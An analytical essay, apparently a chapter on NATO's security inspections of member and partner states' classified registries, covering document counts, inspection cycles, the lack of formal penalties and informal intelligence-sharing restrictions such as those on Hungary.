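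The authority's follow-up on its own findings may be the strongest evidence, and an inspector needs only its last two reports on the same site to check it. If both contain the same finding, the authority noticed the problem but failed to get it fixed. The reason could be a lack of legal power, too few staff to go back and look, or reluctance to embarrass an important ministry. Each calls for a different remedy, so the inspector would have to ask which it was.

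### A count that does not match its log

In a hypothetical sub-registry at a foreign ministry, one discrepancy can lead from a clerk's desk to the national authority. In January 2024 staff saw all 212 copies of COSMIC TOP SECRET documents in the registry's charge. Over the next twelve months the log shows 41 copies arriving, 18 leaving for other registries and 29 being shredded. The registry should therefore have 206 copies in January 2025, but staff can find only 203 in the safe.

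The control officer explains two of the three missing copies in an afternoon. A department head signed one out that morning and is still reading it. Staff destroyed another in June and filed the certificate with both signatures, but nobody logged the destruction. The third is copy number 7 of an assessment from NATO headquarters. The log shows that a reader returned it in May, but no record explains why it is missing.

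The inspector has now found two site defects. The missing log entry is a clerical mistake, although an inspector would probably check other entries from the same month. The missing copy is a possible compromise. It may have been misplaced or passed to a foreign intelligence service, and the registry's records don't show which. If the entry for the copy's return is genuine, the inspector can use the records to narrow the search to people who had access to the safe after May.

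(The totals alone could have concealed the loss. If the safe had also contained an extra copy that nobody had logged, staff would have found 204, and after the two easy explanations the numbers would have balanced. For this reason a proper count goes copy by copy.)

The officer writes "one copy, search continuing" on the count result, sends it to the central registry and gets no reply. In September 2025, inspectors from the national authority visit the ministry, examine the safe, the alarm and the clearances, and report that everything is in order. The January 2026 count carries the same note about the same copy. In March, an NOS inspector visits and compares the two counts.

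By then the central registry has had written notice for fourteen months that a COSMIC TOP SECRET document is missing. The national inspectors either didn't read the count or read it and asked no questions. Nobody opened an inquiry or told NATO headquarters, which, as the originator, needed to judge the damage and perhaps change any plans the assessment described. The registry is responsible for losing the copy, but the authority is at least partly responsible for everything that has gone wrong since the first count.

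The inspector would probably ask next for the counts from the country's other sub-registries. If the authority queried every other discrepancy within a month, it may have mishandled only this one. But if four other registries have old notes about missing copies, the authority is evidently collecting the counts without reading them, and replacing the foreign ministry's control officer would not fix that.

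If the authority's staff had telephoned the ministry in January 2025, informed NATO headquarters, opened an inquiry and returned in the spring to check the registry's procedures, the NOS would have good evidence that national supervision worked. The registry would still have the same site defect, and copy number 7 might still be missing.

The authority would be harder to judge if the control officer had lied and reported a complete count. The central registry would then have had nothing to query. The national inspectors could have caught the lie in September by looking for copies themselves, but their chances would have depended on how many they checked. With one copy missing out of 206, a random sample of 20 would include it only about one time in ten, so failing to catch the lie would be little evidence of incompetence. With ten copies missing, the same sample would include at least one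 of them about two times in three.

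## How an inspection visit is arranged and carried out

In the foreign ministry example, national inspectors visited the sub-registry in September 2025 and the NOS inspector came six months later. Only the national visit had a deadline, the 24-month limit for organisations that hold COSMIC TOP SECRET or ATOMAL documents. The NOS must also inspect national systems, but the policy only requires those inspections to be "periodic", so a government can't tell from the rules when the next one is due.

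### The national inspectors' round

The authority doesn't have to inspect an organisation under the 24-month rule if the NOS has inspected it within that time, which avoids duplicate inspections.

This can leave a long gap between the authority's own inspections. Suppose the authority inspects a registry on 10 March 2024, making its next visit due by 10 March 2026, and the NOS inspects the same registry in January 2026. The authority can then skip its visit. On the most natural reading, the 24 months restart with the NOS visit, so the authority doesn't need to return until January 2028, nearly four years after its last inspection. The central registry is the most likely to be affected, since NOS inspectors have a good reason to go there whenever they visit a country. A careful authority would probably inspect anyway, because it can order a registry to change its practices and the NOS can't.

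National inspectors also have to travel, because a country's diplomats and officers abroad hold NATO documents. In December 2009 North Macedonia's Directorate for Security of Classified Information made what it called a regular inspection visit to the country's registries in Belgium. The Directorate's *Inspection of the registers in Brussels and Mons* (2009) lists the country's missions to NATO and the European Union, and an office at SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters near Mons. At the time, the country was called the Republic of Macedonia and was still ten years from joining NATO.

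### The American chain

The United States has a long chain of registries, and its public rules show how each office checks the one below. The Central United States Registry receives all the classified material that NATO headquarters sends to the country. It passes documents to sub-registries, which pass them to control points. These are the offices or company sites that give the documents to readers.

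The Pentagon sub-registry carried out inspections every 18 months, more often than NATO's rule requires. Under Washington Headquarters Services' *Control of North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) Classified Documents* (2011), it received a monthly printout of staff with access to NATO SECRET or higher and held specimen signatures of the officers in charge of each control point. From these records and the yearly count, its inspectors knew before they arrived which documents should be in the safe and who could read them.

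The control points could not copy or forward the most sensitive documents, those marked COSMIC or ATOMAL. They had to return them to the sub-registry for destruction. This made one kind of theft harder, because a clerk at a control point could not keep a document and write a false destruction certificate for it.

(The instruction did not apply to the Joint Staff or to the army, navy and air force, which presumably had sub-registries of their own. An outsider who wanted to judge American supervision would have to look at several parallel branches.)

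Companies come under another sub-registry, at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which supervises American contractors that hold secrets. DCSA's *NATO Sub-Registry* explains the procedure for a company that wins a contract directly from a NATO agency. For a hypothetical radar company in Ohio, it would go like this:

1. While the company is bidding, the NATO agency asks the DCSA to verify the company's facility clearance. After the award, the DCSA sends the agency a certificate.
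2. If the company has to store NATO SECRET or higher on a continuing basis, it notifies the sub-registry. Staff there interview it by telephone about the contract, the security requirements, the place of work and the documents it will hold.
3. The sub-registry formally makes the site a control point. The company appoints a control officer and at least one alternate.
4. The control officer logs the documents, spot-checks them and sends in an inventory by the end of each calendar year. The sub-registry compiles these inventories into its annual muster report to the Central Registry.
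5. Every 24 months, the sub-registry inspects the site.
6. When the contract ends, the company returns the documents unless it has written permission to keep them. It sends in its receipts and destruction certificates, and the sub-registry closes the control point by letter.

According to an earlier version of DCSA's page, the inspection in the fifth step covers information security, physical security and storage, among other things. DCSA applies its 24-month cycle to every control point, including those that hold nothing more sensitive than ordinary NATO SECRET documents, for which NATO sets no such deadline.

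The procedure can miss companies with short contracts. Control point status lasts only as long as the contract, so a company with an 18-month contract could open and close its control point without the sub-registry ever inspecting the site. The sub-registry's only contact with the company might be the telephone interview, one or two inventories and the closing paperwork, although the DCSA would also know the company from its ordinary clearance.

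The NOS could examine this chain without going to Ohio. The DCSA should have a dated record of each inspection, and the Central Registry should have the muster reports. An inspector could choose ten control points and check whether each had been visited in the past 24 months and had completed an inventory every year.

### Eight visits to Sofia and Skopje

Some of the best public evidence about NOS visits comes from the countries that received them. Bulgaria's State Commission on Information Security listed six inspections in its *International Activities 2003-2010*. North Macedonia's Directorate published short notices about two more.

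| Dates of visit | Country | Standing with NATO | Months since the last visit listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–19 February 2003 | Bulgaria | Invited to join | First inspection |
| 7–11 June 2004 | Bulgaria | Member | 16 |
| 8–11 November 2004 | Bulgaria | Member | 5 |
| 17–20 May 2005 | Bulgaria | Member | 6 |
| 11–15 September 2006 | Bulgaria | Member | 16 |
| 27–31 October 2008 | Bulgaria | Member | 25 |
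| 3–5 March 2010 | North Macedonia | Candidate | Not known |
| 7–10 May 2012 | North Macedonia | Candidate | 26 |

Bulgaria joined NATO on 29 March 2004. Inspectors came ten weeks later, and twice more within a year. The gaps then grew to 16 months and 25 months, and the commission recorded no further inspection before its list ended in February 2010. The NOS may have watched a new member closely and then relaxed as its confidence grew. Or each visit may have dealt with a different subject, such as computers or companies. The commission gave only the dates, not the sites or results, so its list doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

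The longest gap in each country was close to two years, the interval that Stewart proposed for the main registries in 1956. Two gaps are weak evidence for a rule, and the NOS may have made a visit to Skopje in 2011 that the Directorate's two notices don't cover. But a two-year cycle would at least be feasible. With 32 members, the NOS would need to make 16 visits a year, which would take a single team 16 working weeks on site if each visit lasted five days. Visits to partners and NATO's own bodies would add to that.

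An office that can decide for itself what "periodic" means can return to a country with weak security after five months and leave one with strong security alone for three years. But outsiders can't tell whether a long gap reflects confidence in the country, a shortage of inspectors or repeated requests from the host to postpone.

### From notice to closing meeting

Hosts know that the inspectors are coming. The Directorate's *NATO Inspection* (2010) described the March visit as part of the NOS's regular programme of inspections. Both Skopje inspections also coincided with a trip by a larger NATO team assessing the country's preparations for membership, and a government has to arrange meetings for such a team well in advance.

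A European Union inspection of Bulgaria gives some idea of how a host uses this time. On 11 February 2005 the State Commission on Information Security held a preparatory meeting with the country's security and public order services. The EU's inspectors arrived almost four weeks later, on 9 March, and stayed for two days. Bulgaria probably prepared at least as much for the NOS, whose visits lasted three to five days. Four weeks is long enough to repair an alarm, renew some briefings and look for a missing signature, so inspectors probably see registries in better order than usual.

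NATO sent two inspectors, Robert Keil and Josef Holubik, to Skopje in 2010 and one in 2012. The national authority, the Directorate, hosted the inspections and was their main subject. In 2010 the inspectors examined all areas of its work. In 2012 the inspector also visited registries at ministries and other state bodies, according to the Directorate's *Inspection visit by the NATO Office of Security (NOS)* (2012), which doesn't name them.

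If a single inspector on a four-day visit spent the first day at the Directorate and the last afternoon in a closing meeting, two and a half days would remain, enough for five registries at half a day each. Somebody therefore has to choose which registries to visit, and the host has some influence over that choice. The short time also favours checking the supervising authority's own files, since an inspector can read its reports on twenty registries in the time it takes to drive to one and count its documents.

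The inspectors give the host a first assessment before they leave. According to the notice from 2012, the inspector "initially assessed the situation as positive" and gave the Directorate additional documents on protecting classified information. The word "initially" suggests that this was an oral summary and that a more considered judgement would follow. The results then went into NATO's final report on the country's progress towards membership.

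Both verdicts were good. The Directorate wrote that the inspectors in 2010 gave "a very favourable assessment of the progress achieved". But the Directorate was reporting on its own results, and it is unlikely to have published a bad one on its website. Praise for progress is also weaker than a finding that the system meets the standard, because a country can improve a great deal and still fall short.

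### Secrecy laws as an entry requirement

The Skopje visits were part of the Membership Action Plan, which NATO launched in 1999 to prepare candidates for membership. That year NATO told candidates they would need safeguards and procedures good enough to protect the most sensitive information, as its unpublished security policy required.

The deadline that mattered was NATO's summit in Prague in November 2002, at which the allies would decide whom to invite. Slovakia and Slovenia passed secrecy laws in 2001, and Estonia amended the one it had. Bulgaria and Romania followed in April 2002. (Two of the three countries that joined in March 1999 had done much the same. The Czech Republic passed its law in 1998 and Poland early in 1999.)

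Romania's Constitutional Court struck down the first version of Romania's law on procedural grounds in April 2001. The Senate's legal committee was considering a revised bill on 3 April 2002 when Colonel Constantin Raicu, who was in charge of protecting state secrets at the Romanian Intelligence Service, came to see the senators. He told them that signals had arrived from Brussels that morning, and that NATO might become critical of Romania if the bill did not pass before 16 April. "We agree with any form," he said, and asked only that they hurry. The senators quickly approved the text that the lower house had already passed.

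Inspectors probably couldn't get an existing member to pass a law in two weeks. But Raicu's remark also shows a flaw in the method, because a government that will accept any form of a law has stopped asking whether the law is good. Article 19, a free-expression group, thought the Romanian restrictions were so broad that they could undermine the right-to-information law that had come into force four months earlier. In Slovakia, protests had forced the cabinet to withdraw a draft in February 2001. In May 2002, Bulgarian legislators from several parties challenged their new law in court, arguing that it violated a constitutional right to information.

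Critics suspected that some governments were using NATO as an excuse for secrecy they already wanted, which was hard to check while NATO's requirements were unpublished. They may be partly right, but NATO's standards had covered every part of government since 1955, so a candidate country that copied them would have produced a sweeping law whatever its motives.

Countries also had more to do after passing a law. The NOS first inspected Bulgaria in February 2003, only a few months after its commission started work and three months after NATO invited it to join at the Prague summit. An American expert then spent time in Sofia between March and June, consulting on security. New members later shared what they had learned. In June 2009, for example, authorities from 14 countries, some still outside NATO, met in Ohrid to compare their experience of preparing for membership, and a representative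 of the NOS attended.

### How partners get access

States that aren't candidates can also receive NATO secrets. The policy requires the NOS to carry out a security survey of any non-NATO entity before certifying that it can protect the information, and to repeat the survey periodically. A survey examines much the same things as an inspection of a member, but it leads to a decision about access. Members already have access, and the NOS doesn't certify them.

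Moldova is a recent example of a country on this path. It is neutral under its constitution and has worked with NATO since 1994. NATO (2026) announced on 19 November 2026 that it and Moldova had concluded an arrangement to help protect the classified information they exchange. Alexandru Musteața, who heads Moldova's Information and Security Service, signed it in Brussels with Galen J. Nace, the director of the NOS.

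The arrangement sets standards for access to classified information and for sending and protecting it. It also divides responsibilities between the authorities and provides for the investigation of security incidents, according to Moldpres' *Republica Moldova și NATO au semnat un aranjament pentru protecția informațiilor clasificate*. It adds detailed procedures to the general security agreement that Moldova signed with NATO 32 years earlier, on 28 October 1994. The signing is evidence that the two sides agree on the rules, but Moldpres mentions no survey or certificate that would show inspectors have already approved Moldova's registries.

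Finland and Sweden went from partner to member without a Membership Action Plan. Both had cooperated with NATO since 1994 and had handled its classified information for years, so the NOS had presumably surveyed them well before they applied in 2022. Sweden joined before the 1997 Agreement bound it, so the allies evidently did not require that treaty for entry, probably because Sweden's earlier arrangements as a partner were still good enough.

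### Why the timing of a visit matters

Inspectors have more influence before a country gets access, because access doesn't begin until somebody approves it. If the NOS reports that a candidate's central registry has no proper vault, the allies can wait until it has one. The delay does them little harm, while the candidate loses time and prestige. Once the country is a member, documents arrive every week unless somebody decides to stop them, and stopping them can't take back what its officials have already read. The new member also has a seat on the North Atlantic Council, so it could block a collective penalty against itself.

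This influence depends on how much the allies care about the result. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, most of them wanted Finland and Sweden in the alliance quickly, and a poor report on a few registries would hardly have stopped them. North Macedonia, by contrast, got its very favourable assessment in 2010 and another good one in 2012, but didn't join until March 2020 because Greece objected to the country's name. Passing the inspection was one of several conditions, and the others could be much harder to meet.

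An early visit also gives inspectors less to look at. A country that has received few NATO documents can show them its laws, locks, training courses and organisation charts, but not ten years of document counts or how its authority responded the last time a COSMIC TOP SECRET copy went missing. A new authority also has hardly any findings of its own to follow up. When the NOS visited Sofia in February 2003, Bulgaria's secrecy law was ten months old, so the authority could not have completed a 24-month round of inspections under it.

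The later visits to Bulgaria could have tested much more. By September 2006 the country had been a member for over two years, so the authority should have inspected every holder of COSMIC TOP SECRET or ATOMAL documents at least once since Bulgaria joined, and the NOS could check whether it had. But the NOS could no longer delay Bulgaria's membership if it disliked what it found.

Partners are in between. The surveys continue after certification, so the NOS can build the same kind of record on a partner as on a member. But a partner has no vote in the Council, and NATO doesn't need its consent to send it fewer documents. If the NOS certifies Moldova and finds its registries neglected a few years later, it will probably have more influence there than it has had in Bulgaria since 2004.

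## What happens to the findings

The NOS can press for repairs but has no executive authority inside a member state, so after the closing meeting the national authority has to fix the problems itself or order one of its registries to do so.

### From the inspectors to the Council

In March 2026, the NOS would report both the hypothetical foreign ministry's loss of copy number 7 of a COSMIC TOP SECRET assessment and the national authority's fourteen months of inaction. NATO headquarters should hear about the loss at once, before anybody drafts an inspection report. The NOS would have to take up the inaction with the national authority itself, which would then be responsible for acting on criticism of its own conduct.

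The rules are less definite about who else learns of the findings. Under the policy, the NOS informs the Security Committee, the Secretary General and the chair of the Military Committee (the alliance's most senior officer) "as appropriate" on the state of security. This gives the NOS a lot of discretion over what to report. It might tell the Secretary General about a missing COSMIC TOP SECRET copy the same day and never mention a few expired training certificates. It could name the country, or say only that several members are slow to follow up their document counts. The policy doesn't entitle allies to see the reports on one another, so a government may not find out that another ally is keeping its documents in a badly run registry.

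The authority might also dispute the finding. It could accept that the copy is missing but insist that its staff only overlooked one note in one year, while the NOS thinks nobody there reads the counts. If the two can't agree, under the policy the dispute goes to the Security Committee.

The director of the NOS chairs that committee and NOS staff support its daily work, according to NATO's *Security Committee*. The director would therefore preside over a dispute about whether the office's own inspectors were right. The authority under criticism also has a seat. The other members may want to be lenient, because the NOS will inspect them one day, or strict, because the inspected country holds their secrets.

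The route can also be slow. The heads of the national authorities must meet at least twice a year, and the committee must report to the North Atlantic Council at least once a year. If the committee only met these minimums, a dispute that arose just after a meeting could wait about six months for the next one, and up to another year for the annual report. The process would probably be faster in practice, because the committee also meets at working level as required and can report to the Council early.

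Since the committee approves the security directives, it can settle some disputes by rewriting a rule. For example, it could specify how soon a central registry must query a count that doesn't balance. That would help the next inspector, but it wouldn't help locate the missing copy number 7. On larger questions the committee only advises the Council.

Any member country can refer a security matter to the committee, so an ally with doubts about another member doesn't have to wait for an inspection. The Secretary General, the Military Committee and the heads of NATO's civil and military bodies can also refer matters. But all of them first need to know that something is wrong, and they may not have seen the inspectors' report.

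### Deadlines and return visits

The policy sets no deadline for a member state to fix a defect. It doesn't require the state to submit a plan of action, or the NOS to return within a set time. The closest requirement is in the computer directive, under which an accreditation authority must approve the plan for correcting what an audit finds. For a national system, though, that authority is normally part of the same country's government.

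The NATO Office of Security (NOS) may well ask for a reply in its letters, as inspection offices usually do. Its two quick return visits to Bulgaria in 2004 and 2005 may have been to check whether earlier problems had been fixed.

If inspectors don't return to check that problems were fixed, they have to rely on the next periodic inspection. If inspections are two years apart, an authority could ignore a March 2026 finding until March 2028.

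A single deadline for every defect would probably work badly. A registry can start collecting second signatures on destruction certificates immediately, but a new vault may take a year to buy and build, and if the national security authority has no legal right to enter a company's premises, parliament has to pass a law. It would make more sense to agree on a deadline for each fix and on the evidence that will show it was made. The NATO Office of Security could check some of that evidence from Brussels, by asking for the log of a weekend alarm test or the next year's document counts, but the evidence would come from the same national authority whose supervision is in doubt.

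### No formal penalty for a member

Neither the policy nor the 1997 Agreement provides for published ratings of member states, or for fines or automatic loss of access when a state does badly in an inspection.

An official who mishandles a document may face discipline or prosecution at home, and companies and partner states can lose their access. The written rules contain no comparable penalty for a member government, even one that neglects its registries for ten years.

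NATO has no automatic penalty for failing an inspection, partly because the members wrote the rules and none of them wanted to give the others a way to punish it. Such a penalty would also hurt the alliance. If NATO stopped sending defence plans to a country with poor registries, that country's air force couldn't carry out its part of the plans, and the allies would have a military problem as well as a security one.

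### How allies share less

The informal penalty is that allies stop sharing intelligence with a country. Originator control makes this easy, because a government doesn't have to put its intelligence into NATO's common channels. It can send a report directly to a few allies or withhold it entirely. This requires no vote or announcement, and the excluded country may never know.

Portugal in 1974 and 1975 is the clearest historical case. A revolution in April 1974 overthrew the dictatorship, and the provisional government that followed included Communists. The American government waited at first but changed its approach after a political crisis on 28 September, according to *Um envolvimento de “baixa intensidade”*, a Portuguese history of the period. The United States sent missions to assess the situation, applied diplomatic and economic pressure, replaced its embassy team and gradually isolated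 Portugal within NATO. It began by moving Portugal out of the Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discuss nuclear weapons policy. On American initiative, NATO cut the country off from nuclear matters.

The reason was the presence of Communists in Portugal's government. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, President Gerald Ford told the Portuguese prime minister, Vasco Gonçalves, in 1975 that some elements in Portugal might not make good NATO partners, and confirmed when asked that he meant the Communists in the government. Ford complained that the government didn't reflect the recent vote, a political judgement unrelated to how well Portuguese registries counted their documents. Still, politics and security weren't entirely separate, since it is hard to imagine American officials crediting a Communist minister with the "unquestioned loyalty" that NATO's clearance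 rules required.

The restriction depended on Portugal accepting it. The main worry in a memorandum from the period, on what would happen if a more radical Portugal stayed in NATO, was that Lisbon would refuse to be left out of military activities. The Americans couldn't count on the other allies either. In September 1975 the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, told Ford that the United States shouldn't give Portugal aid while Communists were in its government, and that Washington was "heading for a split with Europe" over this. The remark is in the State Department's document collection *Portugal, 1973–1976*.

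A leak can have a similar effect much faster. In May 2017, after the bombing of a concert in Manchester, American officials leaked details of the investigation and the *New York Times* published photographs of the bomb site. British police stopped sharing intelligence with their American counterparts (Carnegie Endowment, 2017), then resumed within about a day, after receiving assurances. This was police evidence, not NATO information, but it shows how little procedure one ally needs to cut off another. The suspension also worked better than the Portuguese restrictions in one respect, because the Americans knew exactly what they had done wrong and how to fix it.

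In July 2019, the United States removed Türkiye from the programme to build the F-35 fighter, an unusually public restriction. Türkiye had taken delivery of Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, and the White House argued that Russia could use the system to learn about the aircraft. The United States made this technical and political judgement about a Russian weapon itself, and Türkiye remained a full member of NATO.

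### Hungary and Slovakia

The best recent evidence concerns Hungary under Viktor Orbán, whose government kept close ties with Moscow after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Most of it comes from unnamed officials. In *Goulash*, a newsletter of the investigative outlet VSquare, Panyi (2024) reports that a NATO official told him Hungary was getting less information from its allies, both directly and through NATO's central channels. Allies shared some intelligence in groups that excluded Hungary, and Hungarian officials usually didn't know these groups existed.

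This hurts other members too. The official complained that allies were putting less of their sensitive intelligence into the central channels because Hungary was among the recipients. If seven allies share a report only among themselves to keep it from Hungary, the other 24 members don't get it either, though their registries and politicians may be trustworthy.

A better inspection result wouldn't have helped Hungary much. A former deputy head of another EU country's civilian intelligence agency told Panyi that even if they trusted Hungary's senior intelligence officers, the information might end up in reports on Orbán's desk. A well-run system is supposed to deliver such reports to him, so the allies would have had the same objection even if the NOS had found every safe locked and every copy in its place.

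In March 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, had regularly briefed the Russian foreign minister on EU meetings. Orbán responded by ordering an investigation into what he called the wiretapping of Szijjártó, according to DW.

NATO officials weren't surprised by the allegations, but they described milder consequences inside the alliance than Panyi's source had. According to European Pravda's *Media* (2026), citing the news site Euractiv, a NATO diplomat acknowledged that allies didn't discuss certain operational plans on Ukraine in front of Hungarian officials. The diplomat said this was mainly because the plans dealt with military support and training in which Hungary took no part. That could be ordinary need-to-know practice rather than a penalty. Another source thought Hungary had always been "a lot more responsible" in NATO than in the EU.

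Both accounts may be right, since one is mostly about intelligence and the other about operational plans. Or the diplomat may have preferred a polite explanation. It would be hard for an outsider to tell, because members who don't need the information and members who aren't trusted with it are both left out of the discussion.

Politicians can withhold information informally, which leaves no record in any registry. Gabrielius Landsbergis, a former Lithuanian foreign minister, told Politico that he was warned in 2024 that Hungary might be passing information to Russia, and that he and his colleagues said less when Szijjártó was present. RBC-Ukraine relayed his account, along with a remark by the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, that he spoke at EU meetings "only when strictly necessary", partly because of such suspicions.

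The EU moved sensitive discussions into smaller groups without Hungary, according to Kyiv Post's *EU Limits Intelligence Sharing With Hungary Over Russia Leak Concerns*. But EU leaders held back from formal action because they didn't want to influence Hungary's election on 12 April, according to Politico, as cited in The European Conservative's *Intelligence Row Deepens Rift Between EU and Hungary Ahead of Elections*. An informal restriction can begin at any time because it doesn't need a formal decision that somebody has to defend in public.

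After Orbán lost power, Hungary's new government announced in June that it would restore full military cooperation with NATO, according to Lenta.ru's *Одна страна решила вернуться к полноценному взаимодействию с НАТО* (2026), a Russian report that cites Hungary's defence ministry. Later in the year Hungary expelled ten Russian diplomats (EUalive, *Hungary expels 10 Russian diplomats as Budapest toughens line on Moscow*, 2026). These steps by the new government don't establish that the allies have gone back to sharing information with Hungary as before. If they have, the election was probably a bigger reason than any security inspection.

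Allies have also restricted intelligence sharing with Slovakia since Robert Fico returned as prime minister in 2023, according to the Investigative Center of Ján Kuciak, a Slovak journalists' group whose report Panyi summarised. A change of government seems to have been the trigger here too. In Hungary's case, there was political distrust and also at least one specific warning, which Landsbergis described without publicly saying who gave it.

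None of these restrictions can be traced to an NOS inspection, but that doesn't prove inspections never lead to one. If an inspector found serious problems in an ally's central registry and other governments stopped sending it their best intelligence, all of them would have good reason to keep that secret. Disputes about Russia, by contrast, get reported in the press, so the public cases probably overstate the role of politics.

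The informal penalty of losing access to allies' information seems to be a poor incentive to repair registries. A country loses access if allies distrust its prime minister, even when its clerks are excellent. If they trust the prime minister, it may lose nothing for having careless clerks, especially if the other allies never see the inspectors' report. Officials who don't know that anyone is excluding them also have no reason to change what they do.

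### Whether the reports should stay confidential

One reason to keep inspection reports secret is that a description of a slow guard force or an unrepaired alarm would be useful to a spy. Even limited circulation carries some risk, since Herman Simm, who ran Estonia's national security authority in the early 2000s, was working for Russia.

Confidentiality probably also makes hosts more candid. If the head of an authority expects only other security officials to read the report, he or she can admit that two inspectors have resigned and that nobody has visited the embassies for three years. If newspapers were going to report the admission, a minister might tell the authority to show the inspectors its best registries and say as little as possible. Testing this explanation would require comparing confidential inspections with public ones.

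The drawback is that outsiders can't tell whether anyone repairs the defects. A member of parliament can't find out from public records whether the NOS criticised the national authority last year, or whether it had made the same criticism two years earlier. Favourable findings become public more easily, as they did in Skopje. Historians eventually see more, and NATO's archives now show what the Security Committee argued about in the 1950s, but such disclosures come much too late to help get defects repaired.

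NATO could publish some figures without revealing where security is weak. Suppose it announced each year that its inspectors had made 60 findings across the alliance, that members had corrected 45 of them, and that 15 had been open for more than a year. These totals wouldn't identify the vulnerable sites, but if the 15 became 30 the following year, parliaments would know to ask their own governments about it. The figures would still depend on what the inspectors counted as a finding, and an office that wanted to show more corrections could close cases too easily.

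A government might not be free to publish the whole report on itself. If the report carries a NATO marking, the government would need the consent of NATO, as the originator, to release it even to the domestic press.

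## Where national sovereignty limits the inspectors

The rules mostly favour national governments, although a government may need NATO's consent to publish a report on its own registries. NATO's security policy leaves some decisions entirely to national law and puts some kinds of secret under separate rules. The NATO Office of Security (NOS) can therefore judge only part of a country's system, and the allies have to trust the country on the rest.

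### A single point of entry

The NOS deals with a state through its national security authority. An inspector who wants to see a registry at a Spanish air base asks the Spanish authority to arrange the visit. The inspector has no right to enter the base without national permission, and guards who let a foreigner in without it would presumably break Spanish law.

This is hard to avoid, since base staff need someone in their own government to authorise them to show secret documents to a visitor. But it also limits what NATO's inspectors hear. A clerk at the base might know that the national inspectors approved the registry last year without opening the safe. The clerk could tell the national authority, but it would have reason to be embarrassed. The public rules don't seem to give the clerk a way to report to the NOS, and a clerk who wrote to it privately might well be committing an offence.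 NATO's inspectors would probably learn about the unopened safe only if the authority took them to that base and the clerk spoke up in front of the escort.

An authority could also postpone a visit because of a military exercise or a legal objection. The NOS could complain to the Security Committee, but it cannot impose a penalty.

### Who may read the secrets

Each state grants security clearances to its own citizens. An inspector can confirm that an Italian official has a valid clearance, but would need the background file to judge whether Italy should have granted it.

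The European Union has a similar system for its own secrets, and its rules show how little evidence a member state may have to share. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet, set them out in its *security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013). If an Italian takes a job with the Council's staff that involves secrets, the Italian authority investigates. A favourable reply assures the Council's staff that the authority knows of nothing adverse. If Italy later withdraws the assurance, the Council's staff may ask why, but Italy answers only as far as its own law allows.

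The investigations can also differ between countries. For EU TOP SECRET, investigators must look back at least ten years, or seven if they interview people who know the applicant. They hold interviews only where national law provides for them. One country might ask former colleagues whether an applicant has a drinking problem while another relies on official records, and both would comply. NATO's inspectors can ask an authority about its methods, staff and backlog, but they won't learn from the answers whether it was right about a particular person.

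National law also decides how ministers, members of parliament and judges get access to NATO secrets. One country might vet its ministers like anyone else, while another gives them access because of the office they hold. There is a good argument for leaving this to each country. If a security service could stop a defence minister from reading defence plans, it could in effect overrule the prime minister who made the appointment. Courts also have to protect their independence. Polish judges complained around 2000 about intrusive investigations into whether their lifestyles left them open to pressure, and they would probably have objected as well to an office outside Poland reviewing the results.

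Ministers are among the people with the most access to classified information in any country. An inspector can check whether the registry logged the copy a minister read, but not whether the minister should have been reading it. The allies' worries about Hungary under Viktor Orbán concerned Orbán himself and his foreign minister.

### Stricter rules for NATO's own bodies

Security risk management means working out who might try to steal information, judging how likely and how harmful each kind of theft would be, and choosing protection to match. The policy requires NATO's own civil and military bodies to do this but makes it optional for member states.

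For example, a NATO headquarters and a national ministry might both have registries that meet the minimum standards when a company with Russian owners rents the floor above each. The headquarters has to consider whether it now needs more protection, and an inspector can ask to see the analysis. A sensible ministry would do the same. If it doesn't, the inspector can recommend an analysis, but can't cite a general duty on the ministry to manage risk.

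NATO's rules for computers also treat its own bodies differently from member states. The 2024 directive has an appendix of about eight pages with additional requirements for NATO's own bodies and systems.

Governments probably wanted this freedom because a good risk assessment draws on intelligence about who is spying on them. If NATO made such assessments compulsory, its inspectors could ask to read them. The EU's written rules are stricter. They require a risk management process and make no explicit exception for member states, although members apply all of the rules in accordance with their national laws.

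### Secrets outside the ordinary inspection

Signals intelligence, which agencies collect by intercepting communications and other electronic signals, has separate security rules, and so do American nuclear war plans. Somebody presumably checks the rooms that hold this material, but the allies learn little about those rooms from a favourable NOS report on a country's ordinary registries. In a defence ministry, the signals intelligence office might be across the corridor from the COSMIC registry, with its own staff and log, and a NOS inspector could spend a week in the building without entering that office.

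These are also some of the secrets that would do the most damage if they leaked. An intercepted message can reveal how an agency obtained it, and if the target then changes its codes, the agency may lose the source for good. It makes sense to keep the number of people with access as small as possible, and each inspector adds to it.

The NOS has no mandate over purely national secrets. For example, Norway alone is responsible for protecting a Norwegian report on Russian submarines while the report stays in Norwegian channels. If Norway submits it to NATO, the copies sent to Turkey and Portugal come under NATO's rules, and inspectors can check how the registries there protect them, but the working papers in Oslo remain national documents.

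Norway could instead send its report directly to the United Kingdom. The two governments' own arrangements would then apply, and the NOS would have no authority over the report. Allies tend to share information this way when they distrust another member, as they did with Hungary. This keeps the information from that member, but it also keeps it outside NOS inspections. In an extreme case, the registries that the NOS inspects would be excellent but hold little valuable information.

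The line between national and NATO secrets is harder to draw inside a building, where the same locks and guards may protect both. An inspector who tests the alarm also tests the protection of the host's own secrets. But if a national document disappeared last year from a safe the inspector is checking, the host can call that a national matter, and the inspector might never find out whether the person who took it also had access to NATO papers.

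### A committee of the inspected

Giving the inspectors more power is difficult because the Security Committee is made up of the authorities that the NOS inspects. If Canada proposed letting the inspectors choose registries themselves on the morning of a visit, every authority would have to consider that they might choose its worst one. When the committee decides by silence procedure, one objection is enough to block a text.

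It is hard to think of a better audience for the inspectors' findings than the member states' own security authorities. Governments would be reluctant to tell a panel of outside experts about problems such as faulty alarms, and the authorities at least have a reason to take those problems seriously, because their own countries' secrets are at risk. Companies on a committee supervising their own industry would often lack that incentive.

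The policy lets member states join inspection teams, but only for visits to NATO bodies. A Danish official could join a team to see how a NATO command in Naples stores classified Danish documents. If the same documents were in the Italian defence ministry in Rome, the policy would give Denmark no right to join the inspection.

Italy has an understandable reason to prefer inspectors from the NATO Office of Security (NOS) to inspectors from another member state. A Danish inspector would learn where Italian security was weak and report to the Danish government, while NOS inspectors work for the alliance as a whole. Smaller members lacked this protection in 1951, when officers from three large powers did the checking.

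### How the EU visits its members

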